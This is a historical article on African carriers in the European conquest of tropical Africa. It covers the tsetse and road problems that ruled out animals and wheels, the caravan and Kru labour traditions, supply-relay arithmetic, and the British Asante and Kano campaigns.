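# African porters and carriers in the colonial conquest of Africa

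## Who were the carriers, and why did armies need them?

European powers conquered most of tropical Africa between about 1870 and 1905. Their columns marched on foot through country where horses, mules and oxen soon died and there were almost no railways. African carriers, also called porters, carried the columns' food, ammunition, dismantled guns and wounded on their heads and shoulders. Some were professionals who worked for a wage. Soldiers or chiefs forced many others to serve, a practice called impressment. A conquest column used hundreds or thousands of carriers. The armies that fought in East Africa during the First World War used hundreds of thousands, and most of the surviving statistics come from that campaign.

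In military history, a carrier is a person who transports loads on foot for an army. British records often count carriers as "followers", the army's term for anyone who served with a force but was not a soldier, so a figure for followers may also include cooks and stretcher-bearers. First-line carriers marched with a fighting unit and often carried its guns or ammunition. Greiner's *Those Were Difficult Days Indeed* (2022) describes a small permanent body of them in German East Africa (present-day Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi), where from 1909 the colonial army, the Schutztruppe, attached 50 professional porters to each of its 14 companies. Second-line carriers worked behind the troops on the line of communication, the route from a port, river landing or railway to the front.

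### Why animals, wheels and boats failed

The tsetse, a biting fly found only in Africa, transmits single-celled blood parasites called trypanosomes. They cause trypanosomiasis, known as sleeping sickness in people and nagana in livestock. *Sleeping Sickness at the Crossroads* (Burri, 2020) gives the fly's range as eight million square kilometres between 14° North and 20° South, roughly from the Sahel to southern Zimbabwe. African game animals tolerate most species of the parasite, but most domestic animals are susceptible to some of them. A horse or an ox marching through game country was therefore likely to encounter flies that had already fed on infected animals.

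Nobody understood this mechanism when the conquest began. The army surgeon David Bruce worked it out in the 1890s, and *The Tsetse Fly*, an August 1896 editorial in an American medical journal, summarised his evidence. When he took flies out of the fly country, their bites did not harm susceptible animals unless the flies had first bitten a sick animal, in which case the bites were fatal. The blood of sick animals contained a trypanosome. According to the editorial, the disease caused fever and wasting and always killed horses, donkeys and dogs, though cattle sometimes recovered.

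People in the region kept some livestock despite tsetse. In north-eastern Tanzania, for example, they kept cattle in the more densely settled neighbourhoods, but an army would have had trouble walking animals for weeks through the bush between such places. *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development* (Alsan 2015) found that African ethnic groups in areas suitable for the fly were less likely to use domesticated animals or the plough, and lived at lower densities. The same correlations do not appear in the tropics outside Africa, where there is no tsetse, so a hot climate alone is a poor explanation. Thin settlement also left a marching column with fewer villages from which to get food.

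Travellers still tried to use animals. In March 1866 David Livingstone, the Scottish missionary explorer, loaded six camels, four buffalo, two mules and four donkeys onto a dhow at Zanzibar to test them on the mainland. Ten years later the London Missionary Society drove an ox-cart from the coast to Mpwapwa in central Tanzania. In 1877 the Church Missionary Society started a road and bought oxen, almost all of which died of trypanosomiasis. *The Past, Present and Future of Domestic Equines in Tanzania* (Wilson 2013) reports that most early attempts to use horses, mules and donkeys for transport ended the same way. Both sides in the First World War used donkeys extensively in Tanzania to supplement porters, but the donkeys were slow, competed with the men for water and died in huge numbers.

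The German colonial government spent more than a decade testing alternatives to porters. From 1897 several district offices and military stations bred donkeys, which officials rode, mostly over short distances. The government also experimented with zebras as pack or draught animals, but Greiner reports that none of these animal experiments succeeded. It also paid for test drives with ox-wagons. In 1900 a settler, Alfred Pfüller, planned the first regular wagon service, from Dar es Salaam to Kilosa, but he suspended the business the following year. A light cart could travel on a good surface, but a heavy one got stuck at the first obstacle, and porters had to carry the load onward. Healthy oxen would not have solved this problem, because the cause was the road. Motor vehicles at first did no better. When Paul Graetz set out in 1907 to drive across Africa, porters had to carry his car for most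 of the journey.

The roads were bad because nearly all of them were footpaths. Gerald Portal, a British commissioner, described the typical African road as a strip some ten inches wide that bare feet had worn in the grass. It vanished under thorn and creeper if traffic stopped for a few months. From 1893 German officials tried to turn the main paths into highways at least three metres wide, with drains on both sides. Governor von Götzen conceded in 1904 that the rains ruined most of these roads every year, so that travellers waded knee-deep for hours and sometimes had to swim. The government gave up the scheme in favour of railways after about fifteen years, when some 250 kilometres of highway were complete or at least begun. Porters had hastened the decay by still walking in single file down the middle, which let the edges grow over.

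Railways came too late for the conquest. Work on a line from the port of Tanga began in 1893, but the company went bankrupt after laying forty kilometres of track. The colony's two lines did not reach their inland terminals until 1911 and 1914. Rivers were of limited use because they descend from the interior plateaux in steps, and waterfalls generally blocked them a few hundred miles from the sea, according to the editorial of 1896. The lower Niger, which steamers could ascend, was one exception.

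Theodore Williams, a young official in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia), wrote to his mother in August 1918 that "The only local product is native labour". Gewald (2015) prints the letter in *Forged in the Great War* and notes that Williams first wrote "transport", then crossed it out and wrote "labour".

### The caravan trade of East Africa

Long before the Germans arrived, East Africans had built a transport industry on human porters. African traders pioneered all the major routes, and caravans of the Nyamwezi, a people of west-central Tanzania, reached the Indian Ocean about 1800, according to the College Board's *Caravans and the Impact of Long-Distance Trade*. They brought ivory to ports such as Bagamoyo, opposite Zanzibar. By about 1850 thousands of Nyamwezi men were making the journey every year as porters or traders. A conference paper, *Becoming Heroes* (2016), traces how they linked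 long-distance carrying with elephant hunting, so that carrying became first a celebrated and then a necessary part of a man's working life.

Historians of the region long concentrated on slavery, and whether these porters were free has been disputed. In *‘A Nation of Porters’*, Rockel (2000) argues that most of them were wage workers. He points out that their wages varied with conditions on the routes, and that as demand rose in the second half of the century, caravan operators could recruit enough porters only by paying adequate wages and observing the customs of the work. His doctoral thesis, *Caravan porters of the Nyika*, adds that porters bargained successfully over discipline, rations and pay, and forced wages up at crucial moments. Foreign travellers mostly had to accept these customs. A minority of caravan workers were slaves or freed slaves, and some of them also earned wages, so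 free and unfree porters were not sharply divided. In *Carriers of Culture* (2006), Rockel compares the porters' shared way of working with the "crew cultures" of sailing ships.

The trade depended as much on the people living along the paths as on the travellers. Villagers dug wells, opened markets where caravans bought food, and charged travellers a toll, the *hongo*, usually in imported cloth. Caravan leaders chose among parallel paths according to food, water, safety and the size of the toll. After the 1840s, when the people along one branch of the central route could no longer supply enough food, traffic moved to another branch farther north, through Ugogo. Carrying techniques also varied. A sportsman's article, *Travel and Big Game Shooting*, describes Swahili, Nyamwezi and Kamba porters carrying loads on their heads, and Kikuyu porters resting them in the small of the back, held by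 a strap across the forehead.

German rule, which formally began in 1891, did not end this business. About 100,000 porters a year still reached the coast of German East Africa during the 1890s. Greiner takes that figure from a German official's notes and a colonial newspaper, both from about 1900, so it is better treated as an order of magnitude. He also uses travellers' journals to trace individual careers, which show how experienced some porters were. In 1906 a porter with the travel name Pagazikubwa, "big porter", was on his seventeenth journey with a European and had made seven more for Indian merchants. Another porter, Sabatele, drew a map from memory of his past journeys, which stretched over at least 2,300 kilometres one way.

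### Head-carrying and Kru labour in West Africa

In the forest states of West Africa, including Asante in what is now Ghana, goods also travelled mainly on people's heads. Asante traders sent kola nuts north this way to savanna markets. Merchants there used donkeys, which could not live long in the forest. Carrying was less of a separate profession in the forest states than among the Nyamwezi. Farmers and traders, women as well as men, carried loads as part of ordinary life, and chiefs and merchants put slaves and dependants to the same work.

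The West African coast had one group of specialists for hire, the Kru, from the shore of present-day Liberia. They worked on contract for European ships, and British expeditions took them inland from the 1820s. The chapter *Kru Labor in Expeditions and Military Campaigns* describes their successive voyages. In October 1825 the explorer Hugh Clapperton hired fourteen men at Freetown under a headman, Tom Freeman, to fetch wood and water and work the landing boats. They later served him inland as porters and boatmen. Employers usually continued to hire Kru by the gang, through a headman who brought and directed his own men.

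Kru workers could refuse or leave a job if they disliked the terms, and employers planned accordingly. Before the Niger expedition of 1841, Captain Trotter of the Royal Navy asked for wages above the navy's ordinary rate, plus a bonus of one month's pay for every Kru who stayed to the end. Disease gave him another reason to want them. Malaria killed 54 of 162 crew within weeks of the voyage upriver, but only four of the hundred or so Kru. Quinine reduced such losses in the 1850s, and on the Niger expedition of 1854 no British sailor died of malaria in the first 118 days. The Kru still made up 33 of the 66 people aboard, because the expedition needed people to paddle between ship and shore, cut wood for the boilers and buy food.

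The Kru moved from this work into war. They served with naval brigades (parties of sailors who fought on land) against Asante in 1873–74, in the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879 and in the Sudan in 1884–85. They took soldiers and equipment ashore, carried loads and sometimes fought at the front.

### What armies kept and what they changed

An invading army could use much of the existing caravan system unchanged. German columns advanced inland along the caravan paths, and the administration placed its stations at established caravan hubs. It set the official load at 65 pounds, later 60, similar to the average of 60 to 70 pounds in trade caravans. From 1895 a Central Depot in Dar es Salaam hired experienced porters from the same labour market as the trade caravans to supply the inland stations, and it paid more than commercial caravans did for the march to Mpwapwa. The Depot had about 2,000 regular porters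 in 1896 and 3,000 in 1899.

The porters' power to bargain survived much less well. An officer on campaign who could not find willing men, or did not want to pay them, could send soldiers to take people from the nearest village, who had often never worked as porters. Official caravans marched to government timetables, with soldiers beside the file and whipping as the usual punishment for falling behind, and hired porters were treated much like conscripts. Rockel, whom Greiner follows on this point, found that strikes became rarer and less effective after the colonial takeover, which left desertion as the main form of resistance. Trading caravans had faced robbers and armed disputes over tolls, but in war the carriers of an invading force were a military target. On a narrow path their line could stretch for several kilometres, and thick bush on either side kept soldiers from marching alongside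 to protect them.

### The main campaigns, 1873 to 1918

| Years | Campaign | Present-day country |
|---|---|---|
| 1873–74 | British invasion of Asante | Ghana |
| 1889–93 | German conquest of the coast and the main inland strongholds | Tanzania |
| 1892–94 | French conquest of Dahomey | Benin |
| 1892–94 | War of the Congo Free State against Swahili-Arab traders | Democratic Republic of the Congo |
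| 1895–96 and 1900 | British expeditions to Kumasi, the Asante capital | Ghana |
| 1896–98 | French march from the Atlantic coast to Fashoda on the Nile | Several, ending in South Sudan |
| 1903 | British capture of Kano and Sokoto | Nigeria |
| 1905–07 | Maji Maji War against German rule | Tanzania |
| 1914–16 | British, French and Belgian conquest of German Cameroon | Cameroon |
| 1914–18 | East Africa campaign of the First World War | Tanzania, Kenya, Mozambique and neighbours |

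The figures in the last line of the table are much larger than the rest. When war broke out in 1914, the Schutztruppe's permanent porter units had 700 men. Greiner cites estimates that it used around 192,000 porters over the next four years, and that all the armies in the East Africa campaign together used more than one million. These totals cover the whole war and are well above the number of people carrying loads on any given day. Even so, no column of the 1890s came near them, and a death rate or ration scale from 1917 cannot simply be applied to the wars of conquest.

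## How much could carriers move, and how far?

On a long enough march, a carrier would eat as much food as he could carry. An army supplied on foot therefore needed more carriers the farther it went from its port or railhead, even if the number of soldiers stayed the same. How quickly the number of carriers grew with distance depended on the weight of a load, the weight of a day's food and the length of a day's march.

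The best figures from the conquest years come from the British expedition of 1895–96 to Kumasi, the Asante capital. Reade's *Precis of the Ashanti Expedition, 1895-6* puts the average load at 50 lb. The staff limited packages to 60 lb on the southern part of the route and, with one exception, to 45 lb beyond the river Prah, roughly halfway. The official German load in East Africa was heavier. A European soldier on the Kumasi expedition drew between 2½ and 3 lb of food a day, mostly biscuit or bread and meat. An ordinary carrier, when the army issued him food at all, drew a pound of biscuit and less than a pound of preserved meat.

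Twelve miles is a reasonable round figure for a day's march with a load on a footpath. The British battalion that left Kumasi on 22 January 1896 took about thirteen marches to reach the coast, roughly 140 miles away, or nearly 11 miles a day.

### One carrier, out and back

Suppose a carrier starts with a load of L pounds of food, eats r pounds a day, and walks for D days before he puts the load down and turns round. He eats on the way back as well, so his journey uses up 2rD pounds and he delivers

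L − 2rD.

A carrier who starts with a 60 lb load and eats 2.5 lb of it a day, both out and back, delivers 40 lb after four days and 20 lb after eight. After twelve days, or 144 miles, he delivers nothing. If he does not need food for the return journey, this limit doubles to 24 days. With a 50 lb load and food for the return, the limit is ten days.

This idealised calculation assumes that the whole load is food, that nobody rests or falls ill, and that no other food is available along the way. It also describes a poor way to use carriers, because after ten days a man has 35 lb left and needs 25 lb of that for his journey back.

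### The relay

Armies avoided some of that waste by dividing the line of communication into stages, each a day's march long, with a depot at either end. In a simple relay, a carrier works on only one stage, taking a full load forward one day and walking back empty the next.

Suppose 100 carriers leave the port with 6,000 lb of food. They eat 500 lb in the two days of their round trip, so the first depot gains 5,500 lb. Ninety-two carriers are enough to take that forward, and they eat about 460 lb, which leaves some 5,040 lb at the second depot. Each stage passes on the same fraction of what enters it, 1 − 2r/L, which here is eleven-twelfths. After n stages the fraction left is

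(1 − 2r/L)ⁿ.

In the relay, about half the food is gone after eight stages. Roughly 35% arrives after twelve stages, the distance at which the single carrier delivered nothing, and 11% arrives after twenty-five stages, or 300 miles. The relay delivers more because the men at each depot repack the food into full loads, so fewer people walk the later stages.

The same fraction gives the number of carriers. A thousand soldiers who eat 2.5 lb each need 2,500 lb a day. To deliver that much over twelve stages, about 7,100 lb must leave the port each day. The carriers eat the other 4,600 lb, which is enough for about 1,840 of them at 2.5 lb each. At twenty-five stages, 22,000 lb must leave the port each day and the line needs about 7,800 carriers, so roughly doubling the distance more than quadruples the number of carriers.

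The same rule applies to ammunition. Delivering one 60 lb box of cartridges a day over twelve stages takes two carriers on each stage, or 24 in all, and about 20 more to bring up food for them and for one another. At around fourteen stages, the food carriers begin to outnumber those moving the box. At twenty-five stages, 50 carriers move the box and about 137 move food.

Hodges (1978) writes in *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-1918* that in 1916 Ugandan carriers on the road to Tabora, a town in German East Africa, saw the absurdity of being "the porters who carry the food of the porters" ahead of them. His source was H. B. Thomas, a former carrier officer who published the story in 1962, so it is a recollection and the exact wording may be Thomas's.

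### How the result changes

The relay calculation is quite sensitive to its assumptions. The table changes one or two of them at a time, with the distance fixed at twelve stages and the army at 1,000 soldiers, each on 2.5 lb a day.

| Assumption | Share of food that arrives | Carriers on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lb of food in each load, 2.5 lb a day for each carrier | 35% | 1,840 |
| Carriers buy all their own food on the way | 100% | 1,000 |
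| Carriers lose one day in five to rest, illness or floods | 27% | 2,740 |
| A third of each 60 lb load is packing | 20% | 3,960 |
| 45 lb packages with 29 lb of food in each | 10% | 8,690 |
| The same packages, with carriers on 1.5 lb a day | 27% | 4,510 |

The last two rows describe real packages. Biscuit for the Kumasi expedition travelled in boxes that weighed 45 lb full and held 28 or 29 lb, and a 48 lb case of preserved meat held 30 lb. More than a third of a carrier's load was therefore wood and tin. The commander complained afterwards that the boxes came in too many sizes and wasted transport. He recommended a single larger case weighing 50 or 55 lb in total.

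The last row also shows why a transport officer might be tempted to feed carriers less than soldiers. If the carriers on this line eat 1.5 lb instead of 2.5 lb, the army needs little more than half as many. Officers did set lower rations for carriers. In the Cameroon campaign of 1914–16, according to 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Africa)* (2020), the daily ration was 2,702 calories for soldiers and 1,741 for carriers, and neither was enough. A pound of dry grain has roughly 1,600 calories, so carriers doing heavy work were allotted the equivalent of little more than a pound a day. In July 1917 the government assured the House of Commons that the carriers' ration was adequate for average work (Hansard, 1917). In the field, rations often came late, spoiled or not at all, and hungry carriers had less resistance to disease.

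### Food along the way

Buying food locally helped more than any other change. If the carriers in the table buy their food, the line needs 1,000 carriers instead of 1,840 at twelve stages, and about 2,080 instead of 7,800 at twenty-five. The trade caravans of East Africa had long depended on buying food locally.

The Kumasi expedition used the same method. South of the Prah, the army gave each carrier threepence a day to buy food. North of the river, the staff found that food was also for sale and kept paying this allowance to carriers on the line and in the supply column. Carriers attached to the regiments received half in money and half in rations. Because the carriers bought much of their food along the way, they had less to carry.

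Anderson (2016), in *Norforce*, a study of the British force that invaded German East Africa from the south-west, points out that columns could live off the land in populated districts and in seasons of plenty, but not for long or in large numbers, because subsistence farmers had little to spare. Villages could not supply cartridges or spare parts either. Soldiers who took food without paying fed themselves for a few days but left less for the villagers and for the next column along the same road. Pesek, in *Afrikanische Träger im Ersten Weltkrieg*, describes British troops in 1917 following a German force through country it had already stripped.

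Earlier in the war the Germans had stockpiled grain in their own colony and moved it in relays. According to 1914-1918-online, no carrier in this system was more than a day's travel from home. This closely resembles the simple relay, with the further advantage that a carrier who lives nearby can eat from his own household's stores. His family then supplies his food, which does not appear in the army's accounts.

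### Depots, boats and shorter lines

Depots let an army do much of the carrying before the soldiers arrived to eat the food, though they did not reduce the amount that carriers ate. For the march to Kumasi, the staff finished stocking the depots south of the Prah before the main body landed. North of the river, they at first put depots close together so that a general panic among the carriers would not stop supplies altogether. They later concentrated the stores at Kwisa, the forward depot, which then held thirty days' food for the force beyond the river.

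The surest way to save carriers was to shorten the distance they had to walk. Anderson describes the supply line of Norforce, which ran 2,660 kilometres from the South African port of Durban to the northern tip of Lake Nyasa (now Lake Malawi). Ocean and coastal steamers, a river steamer, a railway, lorries and a lake steamer covered nearly all of it. Carriers covered the 130 kilometres between Zomba and the lake, until cars replaced them. At 12 miles a day, that distance is about seven stages, over which the simple relay would deliver 54% of the food. Over 2,660 kilometres, it would deliver less than one pound in 100,000. Beyond the lake, the fighting columns went on foot and needed their own carriers. In Northern Rhodesia, canoes served the same purpose as steamers, and their crews also picked up food along the way.

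### Lost days, escorts and baggage

Everything that slowed a carrier down increased the amount he ate for each load he delivered. If a flooded path or a broken bridge turns a two-day round trip into a three-day one, the share that arrives after twelve stages falls from 35% to 20%, and the number of carriers needed more than doubles. Sick carriers have the same effect, because they eat without carrying. Hodges describes exceptionally heavy rains in East Africa in 1916 and 1917. In 1917, when the British had about 180,000 carriers with their troops, their commander asked for 15,000 new ones every month, or one in twelve, to replace losses, according to Pesek. The replacements also had to eat on their way to the front.

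Guards also ate, but they carried no supplies. When the supply and ammunition columns closed up for the last march to Kumasi, three companies of infantry, a company of constabulary and a machine gun went with them.

The fighting troops had a great deal of baggage. On the Kumasi expedition one carrier carried the kits of two soldiers, another carried the cooking pots of eight, and each regimental officer had two carriers for his kit and cooking utensils. A hundred soldiers therefore needed more than sixty carriers, not counting those who carried their food. Two carriers per hundred men brought drinking water, and each battalion of white troops had a separate water column of 40 to 50 carriers beyond the Prah. Ten light guns, machine guns and rocket troughs needed 278 carriers. Staff officers, engineers, transport and medical officers, battalion commanders and adjutants were entitled to hammocks,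 each with six bearers, or eight for the general staff. A soldier who became too ill to walk also needed six bearers.

Carrier allowances varied a good deal between armies. Pesek reports that German officers in the First World War had about six carriers each for their belongings and equipment, but only two in the last two years of the war. German soldiers and non-commissioned officers usually had one to three. Some Belgian officers had as many as eighteen.

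Baggage carriers added to the work of the whole line because they too had to be supplied at the front. If each of the 1,000 soldiers has one carrier on the same ration, the food needed at the front doubles. The twelve-stage relay then needs 3,680 carriers instead of 1,840, and the total, including the 1,000 baggage carriers, rises to 4,680.

### Carriers and soldiers in the records

The simple twelve-stage relay can be tested against the Kumasi expedition, whose staff counted 14,876 carriers by task on 14 January 1896. The depots had provided for at most 1,180 Europeans and 500 constabulary. Leaving out the African levies who also took part, there were about nine carriers for each of these men, while the relay needs fewer than two. About 7,400 carriers worked between the coast and Kwisa, and 2,000 more were in the supply column that followed the troops beyond it. Some 2,900, almost a fifth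 of the total, carried hammocks or served the bearer company and field hospital. The remaining 2,560 or so moved the units' baggage, guns and ammunition.

According to Reade, the supply column had about 2,000 carriers and held ten days' food for 800 Europeans and five days' food for 500 constabulary and 4,000 carriers. At the official rations, this food would weigh 55,000 to 64,000 lb. With packing added, it would make 1,750 to 2,250 loads of 45 to 50 lb, which fits the number of carriers in the column well. More than half of the food, by weight, was for carriers.

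The relay behind it fits less closely. A day's packaged food for the same 5,300 people was about 300 loads. The hammock service divided the road from the coast to Kwisa into eight stages. With two carriers on each stage for every daily load, the relay would have needed about 4,800 carriers, provided that they bought their own food. It actually had 7,400. This gap is not surprising, because some of those people worked around the port, and the line also had to move ammunition and tools and build up the thirty days' reserve at Kwisa. The high ratio on this expedition therefore came mostly from packing, baggage, hammocks and how quickly the army wanted its stores, and had little to do with carriers eating their loads on the way.

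The records for East Africa are harder to use. Pesek gives over 60,000 soldiers and about 180,000 carriers on the British side in mid-1917, or three carriers per soldier. In the simple relay, that ratio is just enough to feed an army sixteen stages from its railhead, with nobody left to carry ammunition, baggage or the sick. In practice there were too few carriers. The army halved the soldiers' rations, and many went hungry. The shortage fits the arithmetic but does not confirm it, because each column was a different distance from the railhead and lorries carried some of the loads when the roads allowed.

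The ratio of carriers to soldiers also depends on who is counted. According to figures in Hodges, the Military Labour Bureau, the main British carrier organisation, had about 105,000 people from British and German East Africa in the field on 30 June 1917. That is fewer than two for each soldier, but it excludes personal servants and casual labourers. The Belgian ratio looks lower still, with 10,000 to 15,000 carriers at any one time for about 9,000 African troops. But the Belgians also relied on Uganda, whose records list 120,000 "job porters" hired for food supplies and to move Belgian munitions.

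1914-1918-online, citing the historian Edward Paice, gives a much higher figure, stating that carriers multiplied the manpower the British needed in East Africa by ten or more. The simple relay reaches a factor of ten only after 26 or 27 stages, well over 300 miles, and neither count for 1917 is close to that factor. The claim is easier to reconcile with the number of people recruited over the whole war, which includes replacements for those who died, deserted or went home.

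## How did carriers sustain the British campaigns in West Africa?

British columns reached Kumasi in 1874, 1896 and 1900, and in 1903 another took Kano and Sokoto, in what is now northern Nigeria. The first campaign nearly stopped when its carriers went home. The staffs of later campaigns planned hard to keep this from happening again, and in 1895–96 they largely succeeded. The 1903 column kept moving, but far more of its carriers than its soldiers seem to have died.

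### The Asante war of 1873–74

By the end of 1873, an Asante army that had invaded the British Protectorate on the Gold Coast had withdrawn across the river Prah. Major-General Sir Garnet Wolseley planned to follow it to Kumasi with battalions from Britain, win quickly and put them back on their ships before the season when fever was worst. To do this, he had to stock the road with supplies before they marched. Benson writes in *The Anglo-Ashanti Wars* that other means of transport proved unworkable, and that Wolseley decided to use 8,500 Fante from the coast as carriers.

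According to Benson, so many carriers deserted that the supply had run out by the fourth day. Luscombe, in *Ashanti War*, places the desertion at Mansu, after a march of 30 miles. His note is short and cites no sources, but it fits Benson's account, because Mansu is about 34 miles from Cape Coast, or three marches with a load. Neither writer says how many left.

If several thousand carriers left, the depots beyond Mansu would stay empty. A thousand carriers with loads of 50 lb each, as in 1895–96, could move 50,000 lb forward by one stage. That is about twenty days' food for a thousand soldiers, before any allowance for packing. Without stocked depots, Wolseley would have to keep his white troops waiting on the coast or march them into a forest where he could not feed them, and the fever season was approaching.

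Wolseley converted the West India Regiments from a fighting force into a transport unit that carried supplies up the road. These were regular British units of black soldiers, raised for service in the Caribbean and by then stationed partly in West Africa. They had done much of the fighting before the battalions from Britain arrived. James Caulfield, an officer of the 2nd West India Regiment whom Benson quotes, thought their transport work had "a most important influence on the future of the campaign".

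Wolseley chose the West Indians partly out of necessity, but they were also the soldiers he was most willing to take out of the fighting, because he already wanted white troops at the front. He had written in 1873 that West Indian soldiers made much less impression on the Asante than the same number of Europeans would. Caulfield complained that the regiment had borne the brunt of the campaign for over eight months and then had no share in the entry into Kumasi.

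In his dispatch from Kumasi on 5 February 1874, Wolseley thanked Commodore Hewett for lending Kru sailors as carriers when transport difficulties were greatest. Luscombe adds that soldiers had to carry their own supplies and drag guns.

These were temporary measures. For a lasting solution, Wolseley gave Lieutenant-Colonel George Colley sole charge of the line of communication, with 22 special service officers and six officers of the Control Department, the army's supply branch. Wolseley concluded from the crisis that in a war of this kind, the officer who commands the transport must also command the road, and must be a combatant officer. Carriers, depots, escorts and camps all had to work together, and an official with authority over only the loads could not order soldiers to guard them. Wolseley wrote in a dispatch that Colley soon had the transport working satisfactorily and that the men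 were well fed throughout. He was writing partly to recommend officers for reward, so his account is probably generous, but the army did reach Kumasi.

Wolseley's column fought its way to Kumasi over the last few marches. On 2 February he left all his tents and baggage in a fortified post at Agemmum, which reduced the number of carriers in the column, and his troops spent the following night in the open during a tornado. On 4 February they fought for more than six hours beyond the river Ordah. The Rifle Brigade took the village of Ordahsu at nine in the morning. Soldiers then held the mile of road between the river and the village while the reserve ammunition, field hospitals and supplies passed through them. The main advance continued only after that, and the troops entered Kumasi towards six in the evening. Wolseley did not intend to stay. He wrote that if the king refused terms, he would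 destroy the palace and the city and march for the coast at once, and he did so.

The Asante army's powder, shot and food also travelled on people's heads. In February 1874 the army had the shorter supply line, because it was fighting within a few days' march of its capital, while carriers had brought Wolseley's cartridges more than a hundred miles on foot. When Asante armies invaded the coast, their opponents had the shorter line.

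### The expedition of 1895–96

In early 1895 the British government decided that Asante needed a "sterner policy" but postponed it because the dry season was nearly over. The Asante king had agreed in the treaty of 1874 to maintain a road 15 feet wide from Kumasi to the river Prah. Reade reports that by 1891 the stretch north of the river was only a path, heavily blocked by fallen trees. The British ultimatum of autumn 1895 included the road among the king's breaches of the treaty.

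This time the British collected thousands of carriers before the main body of white troops landed after Christmas. The government decided on the expedition on 9 November. Two days later it told the governor, William Maxwell, to build huts along the road and collect a large number of carriers, and it soon set the number at 10,000. When the troops' commander, Colonel Sir Francis Scott, arrived on 13 December, about 5,500 carriers were already at work between Cape Coast and Mansu. The same day, the colony passed an ordinance that compelled the local kings to supply carriers at a fixed wage, in proportion to the size of their peoples. The number of carriers passed 8,000 by 21 December and 14,000 by mid-January.

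An average of 9,640 carriers worked each day from 13 December to 8 February, for a total of about 560,000 days of work. At the ordinary rate of a shilling a day, this would have cost some £28,000 in wages.

The staff organised carriers in companies of 800, each made up of forty gangs of twenty. Every gang had a headman, and kings and chiefs served as superintendents over their own people where possible. Carriers wore coloured, numbered armlets and a tin ticket with their gang's number. The staff had first planned to hang zinc tallies numbered from 1 to 12,000 round their necks, but this did not work. The members of a gang were jointly responsible for their loads. Their headman carried a waybill, which the next station signed on delivery, and he needed the signed bill to claim the gang's pay.

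Many of the army's arrangements made it harder or more expensive for carriers to leave. The army held back wages until discharge, so a man who deserted after a month lost a month's pay. His gang remained answerable for his load, and his chief might be at the next depot. Food money, by contrast, came regularly. Each headman carried a roll showing the date up to which an officer had paid his gang, and any station on the road could pay the next instalment, so the gang did not have to return to its starting point to collect it. Reade reported few losses under this system.

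The staff divided the ordinary carriers among five stretches of road between the coast and the forward depot at Kwisa, each under an officer. On 14 January, 4,800 of them were working south of the Prah and 2,600 north of it. About 4,000 others, some of them women, had worked mainly at or near the base, where the staff took on and discharged gangs as needed. Beyond Kwisa, the troops drew food from a column that marched with them. As the troops emptied its loads, the carriers went back to Kwisa, where complete days' rations for the whole force were stacked in piles, one for each gang. A returning gang could pick up its pile and leave with little delay.

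The army also had carriers transport things that were not strictly necessary, such as ice. A machine at Cape Coast supplied the hospitals at the base, at Mansu and at Prahsu, and special carriers took the ice up the road every day. The staff thought the best hammock bearers were 400 men from Sierra Leone, who received 1s 3d a day and rations. They considered the bearers from Cape Coast less willing and less reliable.

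Supervision was the weak point. Major Clayton, the director of transport and supplies, had twelve Army Service Corps officers and quartermasters for both branches, and seven officers attached from other units to help with transport. That was fewer than Colley had in 1874, and Clayton had almost 15,000 people to manage at the peak. Some companies had to share an officer. Clayton reported that the work could not have continued if many of his officers had fallen ill.

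The West India Regiment did not carry loads on this expedition. Three of its four companies guarded the road and ran the camps, which freed other troops for the advance. The fourth marched with the main body.

Scott crossed the Prah on 5 January, as planned, and reached Kumasi on the 17th, a day early. On the final march he allowed each unit to keep only the carriers with its reserve ammunition, water, medical stores, hammocks and half its cooking pots. The other carriers followed the fighting troops in a separate baggage column. The Asante did not resist. On 20 January Maxwell demanded submission and money from King Prempeh. Prempeh submitted but said he could not pay, and the British took him, his mother and several chiefs prisoner. The main force started back on 22 January.

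The expedition tested the transport less severely than the war of 1874 had, because there was no fighting. Each infantryman had 180 rounds within reach: 70 on his person, 60 with his unit's carriers and 50 in the ammunition column. In a battle like the one at Ordahsu, carriers would have had to bring more ammunition from the depots under fire while others carried the wounded back. The army's medical director thought that the medical service would have collapsed under any real strain. There is no evidence from the expedition that the carriers would have stayed in such conditions.

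### The relief of Kumasi in 1900

The British could not choose the season for their 1900 campaign in Asante. That spring the governor, Sir Frederick Hodgson, demanded the Golden Stool, the symbol of the Asante nation. The Asante then rose against colonial rule and besieged the British in the fort at Kumasi. Colonel James Willcocks relieved the fort on 15 July, in the middle of the rains. He did not have six weeks to build huts along the road and fill the depots before his troops marched, and the relief column had to bring food for the garrison as well as for itself.

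Rain made each carrier less useful because flooded paths lengthened the round trip between depots. Wolseley's emergency solution of turning West Indian infantry into carriers had also become much harder to repeat, because there was no large body of them on the road. The army had merged the two West India Regiments in 1888, and Benson records only a limited role in this war for the artillery section of the 3rd Battalion.

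### Kano and Sokoto, 1903

Kano and Sokoto were the leading cities of a Muslim empire in the savanna, and the march against them posed different problems from the march to Kumasi. The country was open, horses could live there, and the defenders had thousands of horsemen. The British could bring supplies part of the way up the Niger and its tributaries, but carriers were scarce beyond the landings. The London Gazette (1901) records that on an earlier march to Zaria, Colonel Thomas Morland could not find enough transport when he left the navigable part of the river Kaduna. He left 50 men at Wushishi with food and ammunition, which were to be sent on bit by bit.

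According to Johnston's *The Fulani Empire of Sokoto* (1967), the high commissioner, Sir Frederick Lugard, had a supply route cleared to Zaria in the autumn of 1902 and stocked a depot there with reserves of food and ammunition. He planned to attack during the dry season, between October and April. The preparations were hard to hide, and a correspondent in Zaria warned the emir of Kano that the British would come for him next. On 5 December the London press printed a Reuters report on the preparations, which surprised the Colonial Office because Lugard had told it almost nothing.

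According to a cable in The Press, *An Expedition to Kano* (1903), 1,050 troops were gathering at Zaria in January, with 37 British officers. The colonial secretary told Parliament that the force that went on to occupy Kano had 839 men of all ranks and brought four field guns and four machine guns (Hansard, 1903).

The best guide to the number of carriers in the Kano column is other columns in the same region. A year earlier, an expedition to Bornu had 615 African soldiers, according to Lugard's *Northern Nigeria. Report for 1902* (1903), and needed about 900 carriers, according to the London Gazette. Some of those carriers took stores for garrisons that the column would leave behind. The Lagos contingent that came up in support in 1903 had 300 men and 300 carriers. Similar ratios would give the Kano column about 850 to 1,200 carriers.

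Even this number strained the supply of labour. In a report forwarded by Lugard (1903), Brigadier-General George Kemball, who took over the expedition in late January, described the usual sources of carriers in the Niger valley as "completely exhausted". He needed 800 more carriers to mobilise a contingent from Southern Nigeria, and two officers went up the river Benue to enlist them.

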